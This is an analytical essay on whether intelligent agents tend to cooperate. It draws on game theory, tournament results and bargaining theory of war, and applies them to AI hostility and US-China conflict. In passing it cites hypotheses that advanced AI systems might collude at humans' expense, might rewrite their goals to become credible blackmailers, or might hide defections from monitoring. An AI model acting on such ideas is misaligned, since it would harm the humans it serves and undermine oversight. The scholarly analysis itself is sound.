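# Do intelligent agents tend to cooperate? The evidence, and its bearing on fears of AI hostility and US-China war

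## The claim that intelligence leads to cooperation

Game theorists, political scientists, economists and AI researchers have all asked whether intelligent agents tend to cooperate. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. An agent cooperates when it acts for a joint gain even though it could do better for itself, at least in the short run, by not doing so. Whether intelligent agents tend to cooperate bears on forecasts of AI hostility and great-power war. AI hostility means action by AI systems that seriously harms or disempowers humans in pursuit of the systems' own goals, with or without malice. Great-power war means direct war between leading military states, chiefly the United States and China.

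The case for expecting cooperation starts from the fact that wars destroy things both sides want and cheating ruins arrangements that benefit everyone. Agents intelligent enough to see these losses should find a way to avoid them. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton poses this as a puzzle about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. Why would rational parties end up in a costly conflict if there is another outcome they all prefer?

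This claim has three versions, which differ in strength. The general version is that intelligent agents generally cooperate, and that more intelligent ones cooperate more. The investor Peter Diamandis makes this claim about AI in *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI* (2026), writing, "Cooperation is the Nash equilibrium of high intelligence." *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes cooperation as a "convergent attractor", a state towards which complex systems drift from many starting points, and treats uncooperative superintelligence as the pathological exception. The economist Garett Jones makes a similar claim about people in *Economist Says Higher-IQ People are Nicer and More Cooperative*.

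The more modest, conditional version is that intelligent agents cooperate when conditions make it benefit them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this version and looks for arrangements, such as binding contracts or repeated play, under which even agents that care only about their own payoffs will cooperate. The political scientist Robert Keohane applies it to governments. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he argues that states can cooperate without a dominant power to organise them, provided that their shared interests matter enough and certain other conditions hold. By the same reasoning, a more intelligent agent should also be better at noticing when it would gain by defecting.

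On the null version, intelligence has no bearing on whether an agent cooperates. That depends on what the agent wants and on its circumstances, and an observer who knows these can't predict cooperation any better by learning that the agent is intelligent. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) defend the related position that greater intelligence and knowledge need not make an agent more benevolent.

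### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates how these versions differ. It is the standard two-player example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if none do. Each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect (not cooperate). In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

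| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. B faces the same payoffs, so two players who reason correctly both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

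Tewolde and colleagues point out that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If A believes that B will cooperate with probability *p*, A expects 2*p* from cooperating and 1 + 2*p* from defecting. Trusting B more raises both expected payoffs equally, so A always expects 1 more from defecting.

Better reasoning does not help here, and in a related game it leaves players worse off. In the version of the traveler's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues use, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives the lower price minus $2. If both say $5, they get $5 each. But a player who expects the other to say $5 can say $4 and collect $6, so a careful player rules out $5. Once both have done so, the same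 reasoning rules out $4, and then $3. Players who follow the argument to its end get $2 each, less than two players who never considered it and both said $5.

Read literally, Diamandis's sentence is mistaken. An equilibrium is a property of a game with particular payoffs and rules, not of a level of intelligence. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is defection. His supporting argument is better. He pictures an AI embedded in a dense web of people, institutions and other AIs, and expects it to conclude that trust and trade beat conflict. That may well be right, but it is a conditional claim, because the conclusion depends on the AI being embedded in such a web. Jones acknowledges the same difficulty with the example of a potluck dinner, where the smart thing for each guest is to bring a bag of chips and eat other people's casseroles. If every guest reasons this way, there will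 be only chips to eat.

Self-interested players of this game will not cooperate unless something changes. The rules might change, as they do when the same two players expect to meet again. Tewolde and colleagues also allow for what they call meta-reasoning. For example, a player who is certain that the other is an exact copy of itself might reason that both will make the same choice, so either both get 2 or both get 1.

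Or the players' goals might change. Suppose the numbers stand for money, and A values each unit that goes to B at some fraction *w* of a unit for itself. Cooperating then costs A 1 unit and gives B 2, which A values at 2*w*, so A cooperates when *w* is more than one half. Whether A meets that condition depends on how much it cares about B's gains, not on how intelligent it is.

### Three senses of cooperation

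Most experiments measure cooperation in the strict sense, which is choosing the cooperative move in a social dilemma. Agents can cooperate in this sense without being kind. Keohane cites studies of international crises, along with experiments and simulations, in which strategies that mixed threats and punishments with promises and rewards produced cooperation more effectively than persuasion and good example alone. Cooperation is also not always good for outsiders. Adam Smith distrusted guilds because their members cooperated at the public's expense.

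People also call it cooperation when two parties settle a dispute without fighting. Most disputes do end that way, as Goldstein stresses in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. War gives each side a chance of taking the whole prize, minus whatever the fighting destroys, while a bargain guarantees each side a share and destroys nothing. A state that accepts such a bargain may be sacrificing nothing, because it expects to do worse in a war, whereas a player who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma gives up a better payoff. Keeping the bargain may require a similar sacrifice later, if one side could gain by breaking it. Rival states can also defect on each other over arms and trade for decades without going to war. Peace between them is therefore weak evidence that they would cooperate in a social dilemma, and an arms race is weak evidence that they will fight.

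In its loosest sense, "cooperation" includes cases where agents simply want the same things. Keohane calls this harmony rather than cooperation. In harmony, each actor's policies, pursued without regard for the others, already help the others reach their goals, so no one needs to adjust. For Keohane, actors cooperate only when they see an actual or potential conflict between their policies and adjust those policies to one another.

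His example is trade among friendly countries. All of them would gain overall from open markets, but each government is tempted to protect politically influential industries at home, which pushes costs onto its partners, so they have to negotiate. Even agents that fully share a goal may work together badly. *CooperBench* (January 2026), a test of AI agents that write software, found that agents splitting a workload did much worse than a single agent given all of it. The agents had no conflict of interest, but they coordinated poorly.

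### Intelligence and goals

AI researchers mostly use "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals, whatever those goals are. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) adopts Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The paper then defines "cooperative intelligence" by adding a wide range of partners and counting only goals that bring mutual gains. This is still a skill, and a negotiator who cares only about his client can have a great deal of it.

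Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* makes the same distinction. It describes Cooperative AI as a research field that tries to help agents cooperate more effectively without changing their preferences, which is separate from making them care about others. The essay also gives two ways very capable agents could still end up fighting. They might not consider the conflict costly, in which case there is no peaceful outcome they would all prefer. Or they might be capable enough to wage a costly conflict but not capable enough to avoid one. Anyone who holds the general version of the claim has to deny both possibilities.

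Even if an agent's skill is independent of its goals, skill can still affect how much it cooperates. A highly skilled agent with selfish goals will find more of the deals that serve it, and some of those deals will be cooperative. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that skill could also reshape goals, because an AGI might rewrite its own goals, and let others partly observe them, to become a more credible partner. The paper also notes that rewriting its goals could make the AGI a more credible blackmailer, so the argument gives little comfort by itself.

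People tend to associate intelligence with morality. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine pre-registered studies in which 3,895 participants read about an AI or, in some studies, a man called Tom. Participants rated agents described as more intelligent as more moral. In later studies, the researchers told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had. Participants still expected a more intelligent agent to be more motivated to avoid harm, help others and be fair. When the agent's intelligence was described as rising suddenly, the effect on its expected moral motivation was about twice as large for the AI (1.07 standard deviations) as for Tom (0.56).

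However, in the two studies that compared descriptions of intelligence with descriptions of morality, participants did not see a more intelligent AI as less dangerous. These findings are about intuition, and the intuition could be correct. But they suggest that many people will find the general version of the claim plausible before they hear any argument for it.

### Two inferences and a prediction

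The argument that AI will be friendly is that intelligent agents cooperate and advanced AI will be very intelligent, so advanced AI will cooperate with humans. Even if both premises are true, they don't show that humans will be among the agents it cooperates with. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, coined the name "Super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely capable at cooperating with *other advanced AI*. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that such systems might collude at humans' expense.

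*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) argues that because developers can copy and modify AI agents, similarity may largely determine which agents work together if they value one another only as means to other ends. Similar agents are more likely to share goals and can coordinate more easily. Cooperation between humans and AI also requires humans to cooperate, and *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, reports that studies repeatedly find people often cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial than with a human one.

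The argument for peace between the United States and China has the same form. Its premises are that intelligent agents cooperate and that capable people govern both countries, and its conclusion is that the two will not go to war. It requires only that the countries settle their disputes, which is less than cooperation in the strict sense and far less than shared goals. But it also requires each state to behave like a single intelligent agent, which capable officials do not guarantee.

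Both inferences also run in reverse, from the belief that intelligent agents compete to the expectation of hostile AI or of war.

Goldstein applies the theory of war between states to a conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He concludes that such a war is relatively likely, because each side would find the other's strength hard to judge and because fast-growing AI capabilities would make any deal hard to trust. He excludes AI that is dramatically stronger than humanity, since strategic models don't apply when the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting.

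If one belief about cooperation drives both forecasts, the forecasts should go together: people who expect hostile AI should also tend to expect a war between the United States and China. Let *c* be how strongly a person believes that intelligent agents cooperate. Suppose that each unit of *c* lowers that person's probability of AI hostility by *α* and their probability of war by *β*, and that everything else which moves the two forecasts is unrelated to *c*. Then, across people,

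covariance of the two forecasts = *αβ* × variance of *c* + covariance of everything else.

The prediction is about the first term, but a survey can measure only the sum. The second term could be positive for reasons unrelated to cooperation. Some people are pessimistic about most things. Others may expect AI to cause a war, reasoning that a state that sees its rival nearing a decisive military advantage has a motive to attack before the rival gains it. The second term could also be negative, for instance if some people think a shared fear of AI will bring Washington and Beijing together. A positive correlation would therefore fit the prediction without proving it, and a correlation near zero would be evidence against a strong common cause unless something offset it.

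The prediction applies most clearly to people who hold the general version of the claim. Someone who holds the conditional version can consistently expect the US and China to avoid war and still fear a hostile AI, because two nuclear-armed states that can badly hurt each other have strong reason to settle, while a superintelligence that humans cannot hurt may have none.

### What each kind of evidence can show

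Game theory gives exact results for stated payoffs and rules, but it cannot establish which game describes the relationship between Washington and Beijing, or between an AI system and its developers. The historical record involves the real stakes, but great-power wars are few, each has many tangled causes, and no one measured the intelligence of the governments involved.

Experimenters can vary the rules of a game and measure each player's intelligence. But the players have human motives and usually play for small sums, so a link between intelligence and cooperation among them might not hold for a mind built differently.

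Language models allow more tightly controlled experiments. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a review, argues that researchers can generally observe and set an AI agent's internal states, messages and surroundings, and can therefore isolate what causes cooperation or conflict. But Myers and Everett note that more capable models now tend to match human moral intuitions more closely, which they attribute largely to deliberate safety training. Similarly, a model may cooperate mainly because its developers rewarded cooperation, not because it is intelligent.

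Systems in commercial use face real incentives, which laboratory games only imitate, but an observer can seldom tell what the same system would have done under other rules. Surveys and forecasts are relevant only to the prediction. They can show whether people who hold one of the two expectations tend to hold the other, but both expectations could still be false.

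## When rational agents cooperate: the game theory

### Repeated play

Two players who would defect in a single prisoner's dilemma may cooperate if they expect to meet again, because each can punish the other's defection by defecting later. A short calculation shows how likely another meeting must be.

The payoffs are the same as before. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability, *δ*. Suppose both players use a strategy called grim trigger, cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting in every later round.

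A player who keeps cooperating gets 2 in the first round, 2 more if there is a second round, and so on. Its expected total is

2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2 / (1 − *δ*).

A player who defects in the first round gets 3. Its partner then defects for good, so the best it can do is defect as well and collect 1 a round. Its expected total is

3 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 3 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − *δ* shows that cooperating is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3 − 2*δ*, or *δ* ≥ 1/2. In general, the threshold is the temptation payoff minus the cooperative payoff, divided by the temptation payoff minus the punishment payoff. Here that is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

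| Continuation probability | Expected number of rounds | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

A self-interested player takes the 3 at 0.4, despite the consequences, but cooperates at 0.75. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change this, because the expected future is the same from every round that play reaches.

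The threat is also credible, because once somebody has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply to that is to defect. Game theorists call these strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that neither player would gain by abandoning its strategy at any point, including points the players never expected to reach.

Impatience has the same effect as a short game. If a player values each round's payoff at 90% of the previous round's, and the game has a 0.5 probability of continuing after each round, then the next round's payoff gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 relative to the current one, and the player defects.

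### Reasoning backwards

The calculation assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If both players know the game will last exactly 100 rounds, both defect in round 100, because no later round remains in which defection could be punished. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *How do we really escape Prisoners’ Dilemmas?*, a post on a rationalist forum, presents this reasoning as a contest between strategies. In a population of conditional cooperators, a strategy that defects in the last round does better than the others. Once everyone has copied it, a strategy that defects in the last two rounds does better still. The post notes that the argument works for any game with a known upper limit on its length.

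The traveler's dilemma applies this reasoning to a single choice. In the economist Kaushik Basu's original 1994 version, two travelers claim compensation from an airline for identical lost suitcases. The rules are the same as in the smaller game described earlier, including the $2 bonus and penalty, but claims can go up to $100.

Suppose both travellers start by writing $100. Each step of undercutting they take together costs each of them a dollar, but at every stage a traveller gains by going one step further than the other. After 98 steps, they both write $2 and get $2 each.

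An intelligent traveller will not always write $2, because the best claim depends on what the other traveller writes. Against someone who writes $97, the best claim is $96, and a claim of $2 collects only $4. When experimenters have run the game with a small bonus, most people have claimed close to the top of the range, so a good judge of people would claim a high amount too. The bad result comes when both travellers reason to the end and each knows that the other will. Making both travellers cleverer, and letting them know it, can therefore lose them nearly all the money, though making only one of them cleverer need not hurt either.

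### The folk theorem

Grim trigger shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, but it is one of a vast number of equilibria. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it was widely known among them by the 1950s, though nobody had published it. If the game is likely enough to continue and the players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided that it gives each player a higher average payoff than that player could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma the guaranteed payoff is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less.

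Permanent cooperation passes this test, with each player getting 2 a round. So does alternating each round between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which averages 1.5 each. A pattern in which one player exploits the other can pass too. Suppose that in every ten rounds both cooperate in six, and in the other four A defects while B cooperates. A averages 2.4 and B averages 1.2. If B ever departs from this pattern, A defects permanently and B gets 1 a round, so B does better by going along with it.

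Unconditional defection by both players is also an equilibrium, whatever the continuation probability. Against a partner who always defects, a player who cooperates gets 0 for the round instead of 1 and gains nothing in later rounds.

The theorem therefore supports the conditional version of the claim about intelligence and cooperation, but not the general one. Patient, rational agents can cooperate, but they can also get stuck in mutual defection or in a lopsided deal that neither has reason to leave. A more intelligent player can work out more of these possibilities but may still not know which one its partner expects, and its best move depends on that.

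*The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kangas, 2023) models a population in which some players always defect and others play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying their partner's last move. Cooperation spreads if the share of cooperators is above a tipping point and collapses if it is below.

The totals in the table show how common tit-for-tat must be to outperform defection in a simple case. At a continuation probability of 0.75, a player who meets a tit-for-tat player gets 8 by playing tit-for-tat and 6 by defecting, a gain of 2 for tit-for-tat. Against a defector, tit-for-tat gets 1 less than defection would, because it is exploited once before it starts defecting. Tit-for-tat therefore does better on average when more than a third of the population plays it. At a continuation probability of 0.95, about 5% is enough. Two populations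 with the same rules and equally intelligent members can thus end up with nearly everyone cooperating in one and nearly everyone defecting in the other, because they started with different shares of cooperators. Kangas also finds sharply diminishing returns to punishing defectors more heavily, so harsher penalties are a limited substitute for starting with enough cooperators.

### Axelrod's tournaments

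The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied the problem of many equilibria by running two computer tournaments, in which programs submitted by other people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Knight, Campbell and colleagues describe the rules and rerun the second tournament from the surviving code in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025). Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and its average score determined its rank. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the threshold was (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), again one half.

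Fourteen programs entered the first tournament, and tit-for-tat won. For the second, Axelrod received 63 entries, some from readers of computer hobbyist magazines, and he hid the length of the games so nobody could plan to defect at the end. He set the lengths using a 0.346% chance of stopping after each move, so the continuation probability was about 0.997, far above the threshold. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won again.

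Axelrod credited tit-for-tat's success to five properties: it was never the first to defect, retaliated when the other player defected, went back to cooperating when the other player did, did not try to outscore its partner, and was simple. Tit-for-tat cannot beat its opponent in any single match, since it defects only in reply. It won by doing well with many partners. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review, adds that opponents can easily recognise tit-for-tat and predict its moves, and that the best reply to it is to keep cooperating.

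This result is only partly robust. When Knight and colleagues ran the second tournament 25,000 times, tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs. A little-known entry by Otto Borufsen won another 31%, so Axelrod might have had a different winner with different random numbers. Tit-for-tat also kept its lead in most tournaments when the researchers added as many as four newer strategies. But the field favored tit-for-tat, because entrants knew the results of the first tournament and many wrote programs designed to cooperate with something like it. Across all matches, the programs cooperated 75% of the time.

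Mistakes are a bigger problem. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating and A defects by accident. In the next round B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation, and they keep taking turns defecting. With the payoffs used here, each averages 1.5 instead of 2 until another accident either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. Knight and colleagues reran the tournament with a 1% chance that any move would flip. Average cooperation fell to 65%, tit-for-tat lost its place at the top, and the new winner cooperated slightly less than the average program. Borufsen's program, which finished ahead of tit-for-tat, mostly copies its opponent but has routines for escaping a cycle of retaliation. Every 25 moves, it also checks whether the opponent is worth cooperating with. The researchers concede that the test is a little unfair, because entrants would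 have planned for mistakes if they had expected them.

The result most relevant to intelligence comes from a tournament of 272 strategies, which combined the original entries with a modern library. Researchers had trained eight of the top ten by automated optimisation instead of writing them by hand. These strategies cooperated heavily with one another but not with lower-ranked opponents, and Knight and colleagues think that exploiting weak strategies contributed to their success. No entry from the 1980s finished higher than 16th. Optimisation in this setting produced selective cooperation, rather than the general cooperation that optimists expect or the universal defection of the single game.

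### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies, some of them extortionate, that let one player fix a relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does.

With the payoffs used here, for example, an extortioner can always defect after its partner defects, and cooperate with probability 4/5 after its partner cooperates. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 now and can expect an extra 4/5 × 2 = 1.6 in the next round, so in a long game its best reply is to cooperate every time. The partner then averages 1.6 per round and the extortioner 2.2. Mutual defection would give each of them 1, so the extortioner gains 1.2 over that and its partner gains 0.6. The extortioner's gain is always twice its partner's.

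Here the victim's intelligence leads it to cooperate, and the extortioner collects most of the benefit. The extortioner would do worse against a partner too stubborn or too dull to optimise. Extortioners also do badly against each other, because each cooperates a little less than the other did, until both defect all the time. When Knight and colleagues added strategies from an earlier tournament about zero-determinant play to Axelrod's field, the zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the rankings. The one that came first was generous and cooperated in about 93% of its moves.

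Extortion therefore seems to work poorly in a population with many different partners, but much better against a single partner who is able to learn and has no way to leave.

### Reputation, mediators and contracts

Repetition helps only players who will keep meeting. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compare repetition with three other mechanisms, all of which leave players free to act as they would have without them and add no outside payoffs.

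Under a reputation mechanism, players change partners every round but can look up each new partner's past moves. Under one suitable rule, everyone starts in good standing and loses it permanently by defecting on a partner in good standing. Players cooperate with partners in good standing and defect on the rest. A player who cheats therefore gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, as under grim trigger, so the threshold is again one half.

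The rule requires a lot of information. To tell a cheat from someone who was punishing a cheat, a player has to know whom its partner faced in the past, what those players had done to others, and so on. Tewolde and colleagues show that universal cooperation is still an equilibrium when players have less information, but this equilibrium may rest on threats that the players would not want to carry out.

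A mediator is a third party that players can allow to decide for them. It announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and that if only one delegates, it will defect for that player. Delegating is then never worse than playing for oneself, and it is better if the other player delegates. If B has delegated, A gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself, because the mediator would then defect for B. If B has not delegated, A loses nothing by delegating, since the mediator will defect for A as A would have done.

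A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose the players agree that anyone who cooperates collects 2 from the other player. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each keeps 2. If A cooperates and B defects, A gets 0 + 2 = 2 and B gets 3 − 2 = 1. Each player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Any payment greater than 1 would make cooperating the better choice. But somebody has to enforce the contract, and some things that people value cannot be used to compensate someone else. Tewolde and colleagues also cite work showing that players will not reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each can only promise payments on its own, which is why later designs require both sides to accept.

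The paper covers all four mechanisms in one theorem. Let *s* be an equilibrium of any game in which the players choose once and at the same time, and let *a* be a combination of actions that gives every player more than *s* does. Then the players can obtain the payoffs of *a* in a subgame perfect equilibrium if they have a mediator or a contract, or if they have repetition or fully informed reputation with a high enough continuation probability.

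Each proof has everyone play their part in *a* unless someone deviates, in which case they all return to *s*. In the prisoner's dilemma, *a* is mutual cooperation and *s* is mutual defection. With a mediator, players return to *s* if someone declines to delegate, and with a contract, they do so if someone refuses to sign.

The theorem has the same gap as the folk theorem. Tewolde and colleagues point out that it is still an equilibrium under all these mechanisms for everyone to reject the contract and defect. The theorem also implies that the mechanisms can sustain cooperation equally well, although language models respond to them very differently in practice.

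Promises that nobody enforces do not make cooperation rational, because defection still gives each player 1 more than cooperation. Announcing a fixed move fails for the same reason. In all the mechanisms that work, how a player is treated depends on what that player does, and words alone do not create this dependence.

### Programs that read each other

Very capable agents might be able to build that dependence into themselves. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium for games in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before moving. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

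*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates the idea with a program called IsMeBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate even in a single round. If one player replaces its copy with a program that defects, the other copy defects too, and the player gets 1 instead of 2. But the arrangement is very brittle. If one player adds a comment to the code, the copies no longer match and the original defects, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

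*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which grew out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, uses proofs instead of matching. The simplest program of this type, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why, using a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P* itself. Let *P* be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If *P* were provable, FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make *P* true. The system can prove this from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem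 it can prove *P*. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

FairBot is also hard to exploit. If its opponent is going to defect, a reliable proof system contains no proof that the opponent will cooperate, so FairBot defects too and the opponent gets 1. No program the opponent could switch to would get more than 2, the score for mutual cooperation.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Each agent must be able to read the other's code and verify that the other actually runs it, since an agent could show one program and run another. Searching for proofs also takes time, which the 2016 paper addresses by extending Löb's theorem to programs with limited resources. Governments and people have no source code, and even the developers of a large neural network cannot prove from its parameters how it will act in a negotiation.

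Transparent code does not remove the bad equilibria either. If your opponent has submitted a program that always defects, no program you choose will get you more than 1. One player can also still exploit the other. Suppose A submits a program that defects 40% of the time if the other program is certain to cooperate, and always defects otherwise. B's best response is to always cooperate, for an average of 1.2, while A gets 2.4. These are the same averages as in the lopsided deal from the repeated game, but A can now impose them in a single round. Players who can make credible commitments can also make credible threats, and the outcome depends heavily on who commits first.

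### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, imagined agents who cannot read each other's code but know that they reason alike. In his story, a trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, who may not communicate, and offers a billion dollars to anyone who is the only one to send a telegram. If they all reach the same definite answer, nobody wins, because either all of them send a telegram or none do. Their best shared plan is for each to send one with a probability of 1 in 20, which gives a 38% chance that exactly one of them does and wins the money.

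In the prisoner's dilemma, this extends the earlier reasoning about exact copies to any two players who think alike. Because they will make the same choice, they can only get 2 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting. A superrational player therefore cooperates with another superrational player and defects against anyone else. Hofstadter thought the United States and the Soviet Union failed to recognize the same symmetry in their "colossally blockheaded" opposition.

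The standard objection is that A's choice does not cause B's. A gets 1 more by defecting whatever B does, so cooperating in the hope of making B cooperate looks like magical thinking. *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hofstadter's reply, in which he denied any mystical causation and said he was only assuming that "reasoning is universal, at least among rational thinkers".

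Philosophers disagree about which side is right. Causal decision theorists recommend defecting because they hold that an agent should consider only what its choice causes. Evidential decision theorists hold that an agent should also consider what its choice is evidence of, including how other agents like itself will choose.

On the evidential view, whether to cooperate depends on how similar the players are. Suppose A thinks B will make the same choice as A with probability *r*, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2*r*, and defecting has an expected payoff of *r* + 3(1 − *r*), or 3 − 2*r*. Cooperating is better when *r* is above 3/4, so even someone who accepts the argument needs to be quite confident that the other player reasons as they do.

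That confidence is hard to justify between people. *Superrationality*, a message to a futurist mailing list, objects that Hofstadter could not persuade his own friends and colleagues, and that experts still did not use his idea twenty years later. If his friends did not reason as he did, the symmetry he relied on was missing. The point about experts is out of date, because Tewolde and colleagues list cooperation based on similarity among the mechanisms that theorists study. Still, the assumption of symmetry fits copies of one AI system much better than it fits two governments, or an AI system and a human.

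### What intelligence changes

Intelligence contributes most clearly through foresight. A player who ignores the future defects however likely the game is to continue. One who can work through the sums cooperates when the probability of another round is 0.75 and the partner is using grim trigger. But the same calculation favours defection when that probability is 0.4, and defection throughout when the players know when the game will end. Better foresight therefore makes players follow their incentives more closely, whether those favour cooperation or defection.

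Intelligence also affects whether defectors get caught. So far we have assumed that every defection is visible. Suppose instead that a defection is detected only with probability *q*, and that an undetected one has no consequences. Defecting once gains 1, but a detected defector loses 1 in every later round, an expected total of *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation then survives only if *q* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) is at least 1. Players must detect at least a third of defections if the continuation probability is 0.75, and all of them if it is 0.5. Agents that are good at monitoring each other can therefore cooperate where others could not, but agents that are better at hiding defections than at detecting them may lose cooperation they would otherwise have had.

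Agents who can commit themselves, by writing enforceable contracts or proving what their own code will do, can cooperate in ways that people can't, but they can also use the same tools to extort. Skill at any of these things doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. They also need a shared expectation, which may come from history, convention or a proposal that everyone happens to accept.

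Finally, greater capability can change the payoffs. The threshold of one half depends on both players getting only 1 when cooperation breaks down. If A became strong enough to get 1.5 from mutual defection, its threshold would rise to (3 − 2)/(3 − 1.5), or about 0.67. If it could get 1.9, the threshold would be 0.91. If A could do as well without B's cooperation as with it, A would defect at any continuation probability below 1, however far ahead it could plan.

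## Why rational states fight, and how often great powers have

Two governments in a dispute can fight for the whole prize, an option that players of the prisoner's dilemma lack. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments sometimes fight when a bargain would spare both sides the losses of war.

He accepted that some leaders are irrational, and that others start wars because they will enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He set those cases aside to ask whether two states could still go to war if each behaved like a single rational agent. If they could, that would count against the general claim that intelligent agents tend to cooperate, because stupidity couldn't explain such a war.

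### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A therefore prefers any share above 50 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 30, which leaves A with less than 70.

The shares between 50 and 70 form the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is 20, the total cost of the war they avoid. If A were stronger, the range would move up but not disappear.

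Fearon's result needs three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side is drawn to gambling, so each likes a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. (Fearon thinks Hitler may have been an exception.) Third, the sides can divide the prize finely enough to agree on a split inside the range.

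Several familiar explanations of war are incomplete. One is that A expects to gain from fighting, but A would gain more from a deal. Another is that no world government exists to stop A from attacking, which explains why A can attack but not why it would want to.

### Secrets and bluffing

The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 60%, but B puts its own at 70%. After costs, A expects 50 from fighting and B expects 60. Those add up to 110, so no division of 100 satisfies both. With these costs, the bargaining range disappears once the two estimates add up to more than 120%.

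Rational states should be able to clear up such a disagreement. Fearon relies on an argument by the game theorist John Harsanyi that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If A and B disagree, each must know something that the other doesn't, such as its own war plans or how long its population would keep fighting. They could pool what they know, agree on the odds and settle.

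But each state can gain by lying. Suppose both agree that A has a 60% chance of winning, but A doesn't know how costly war would be for B. A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is 30 and a 40% chance that it is 10. Suppose also that B accepts a demand when it is indifferent between accepting and fighting. If A demands 70, B accepts either way. If A demands 90, B accepts if its cost is 30 but fights if its cost is 10, which leaves A with an expected 50. The larger demand is therefore worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 to A, more than the certain 70 from the smaller one. A rational A makes the larger demand and takes a 40% risk of war.

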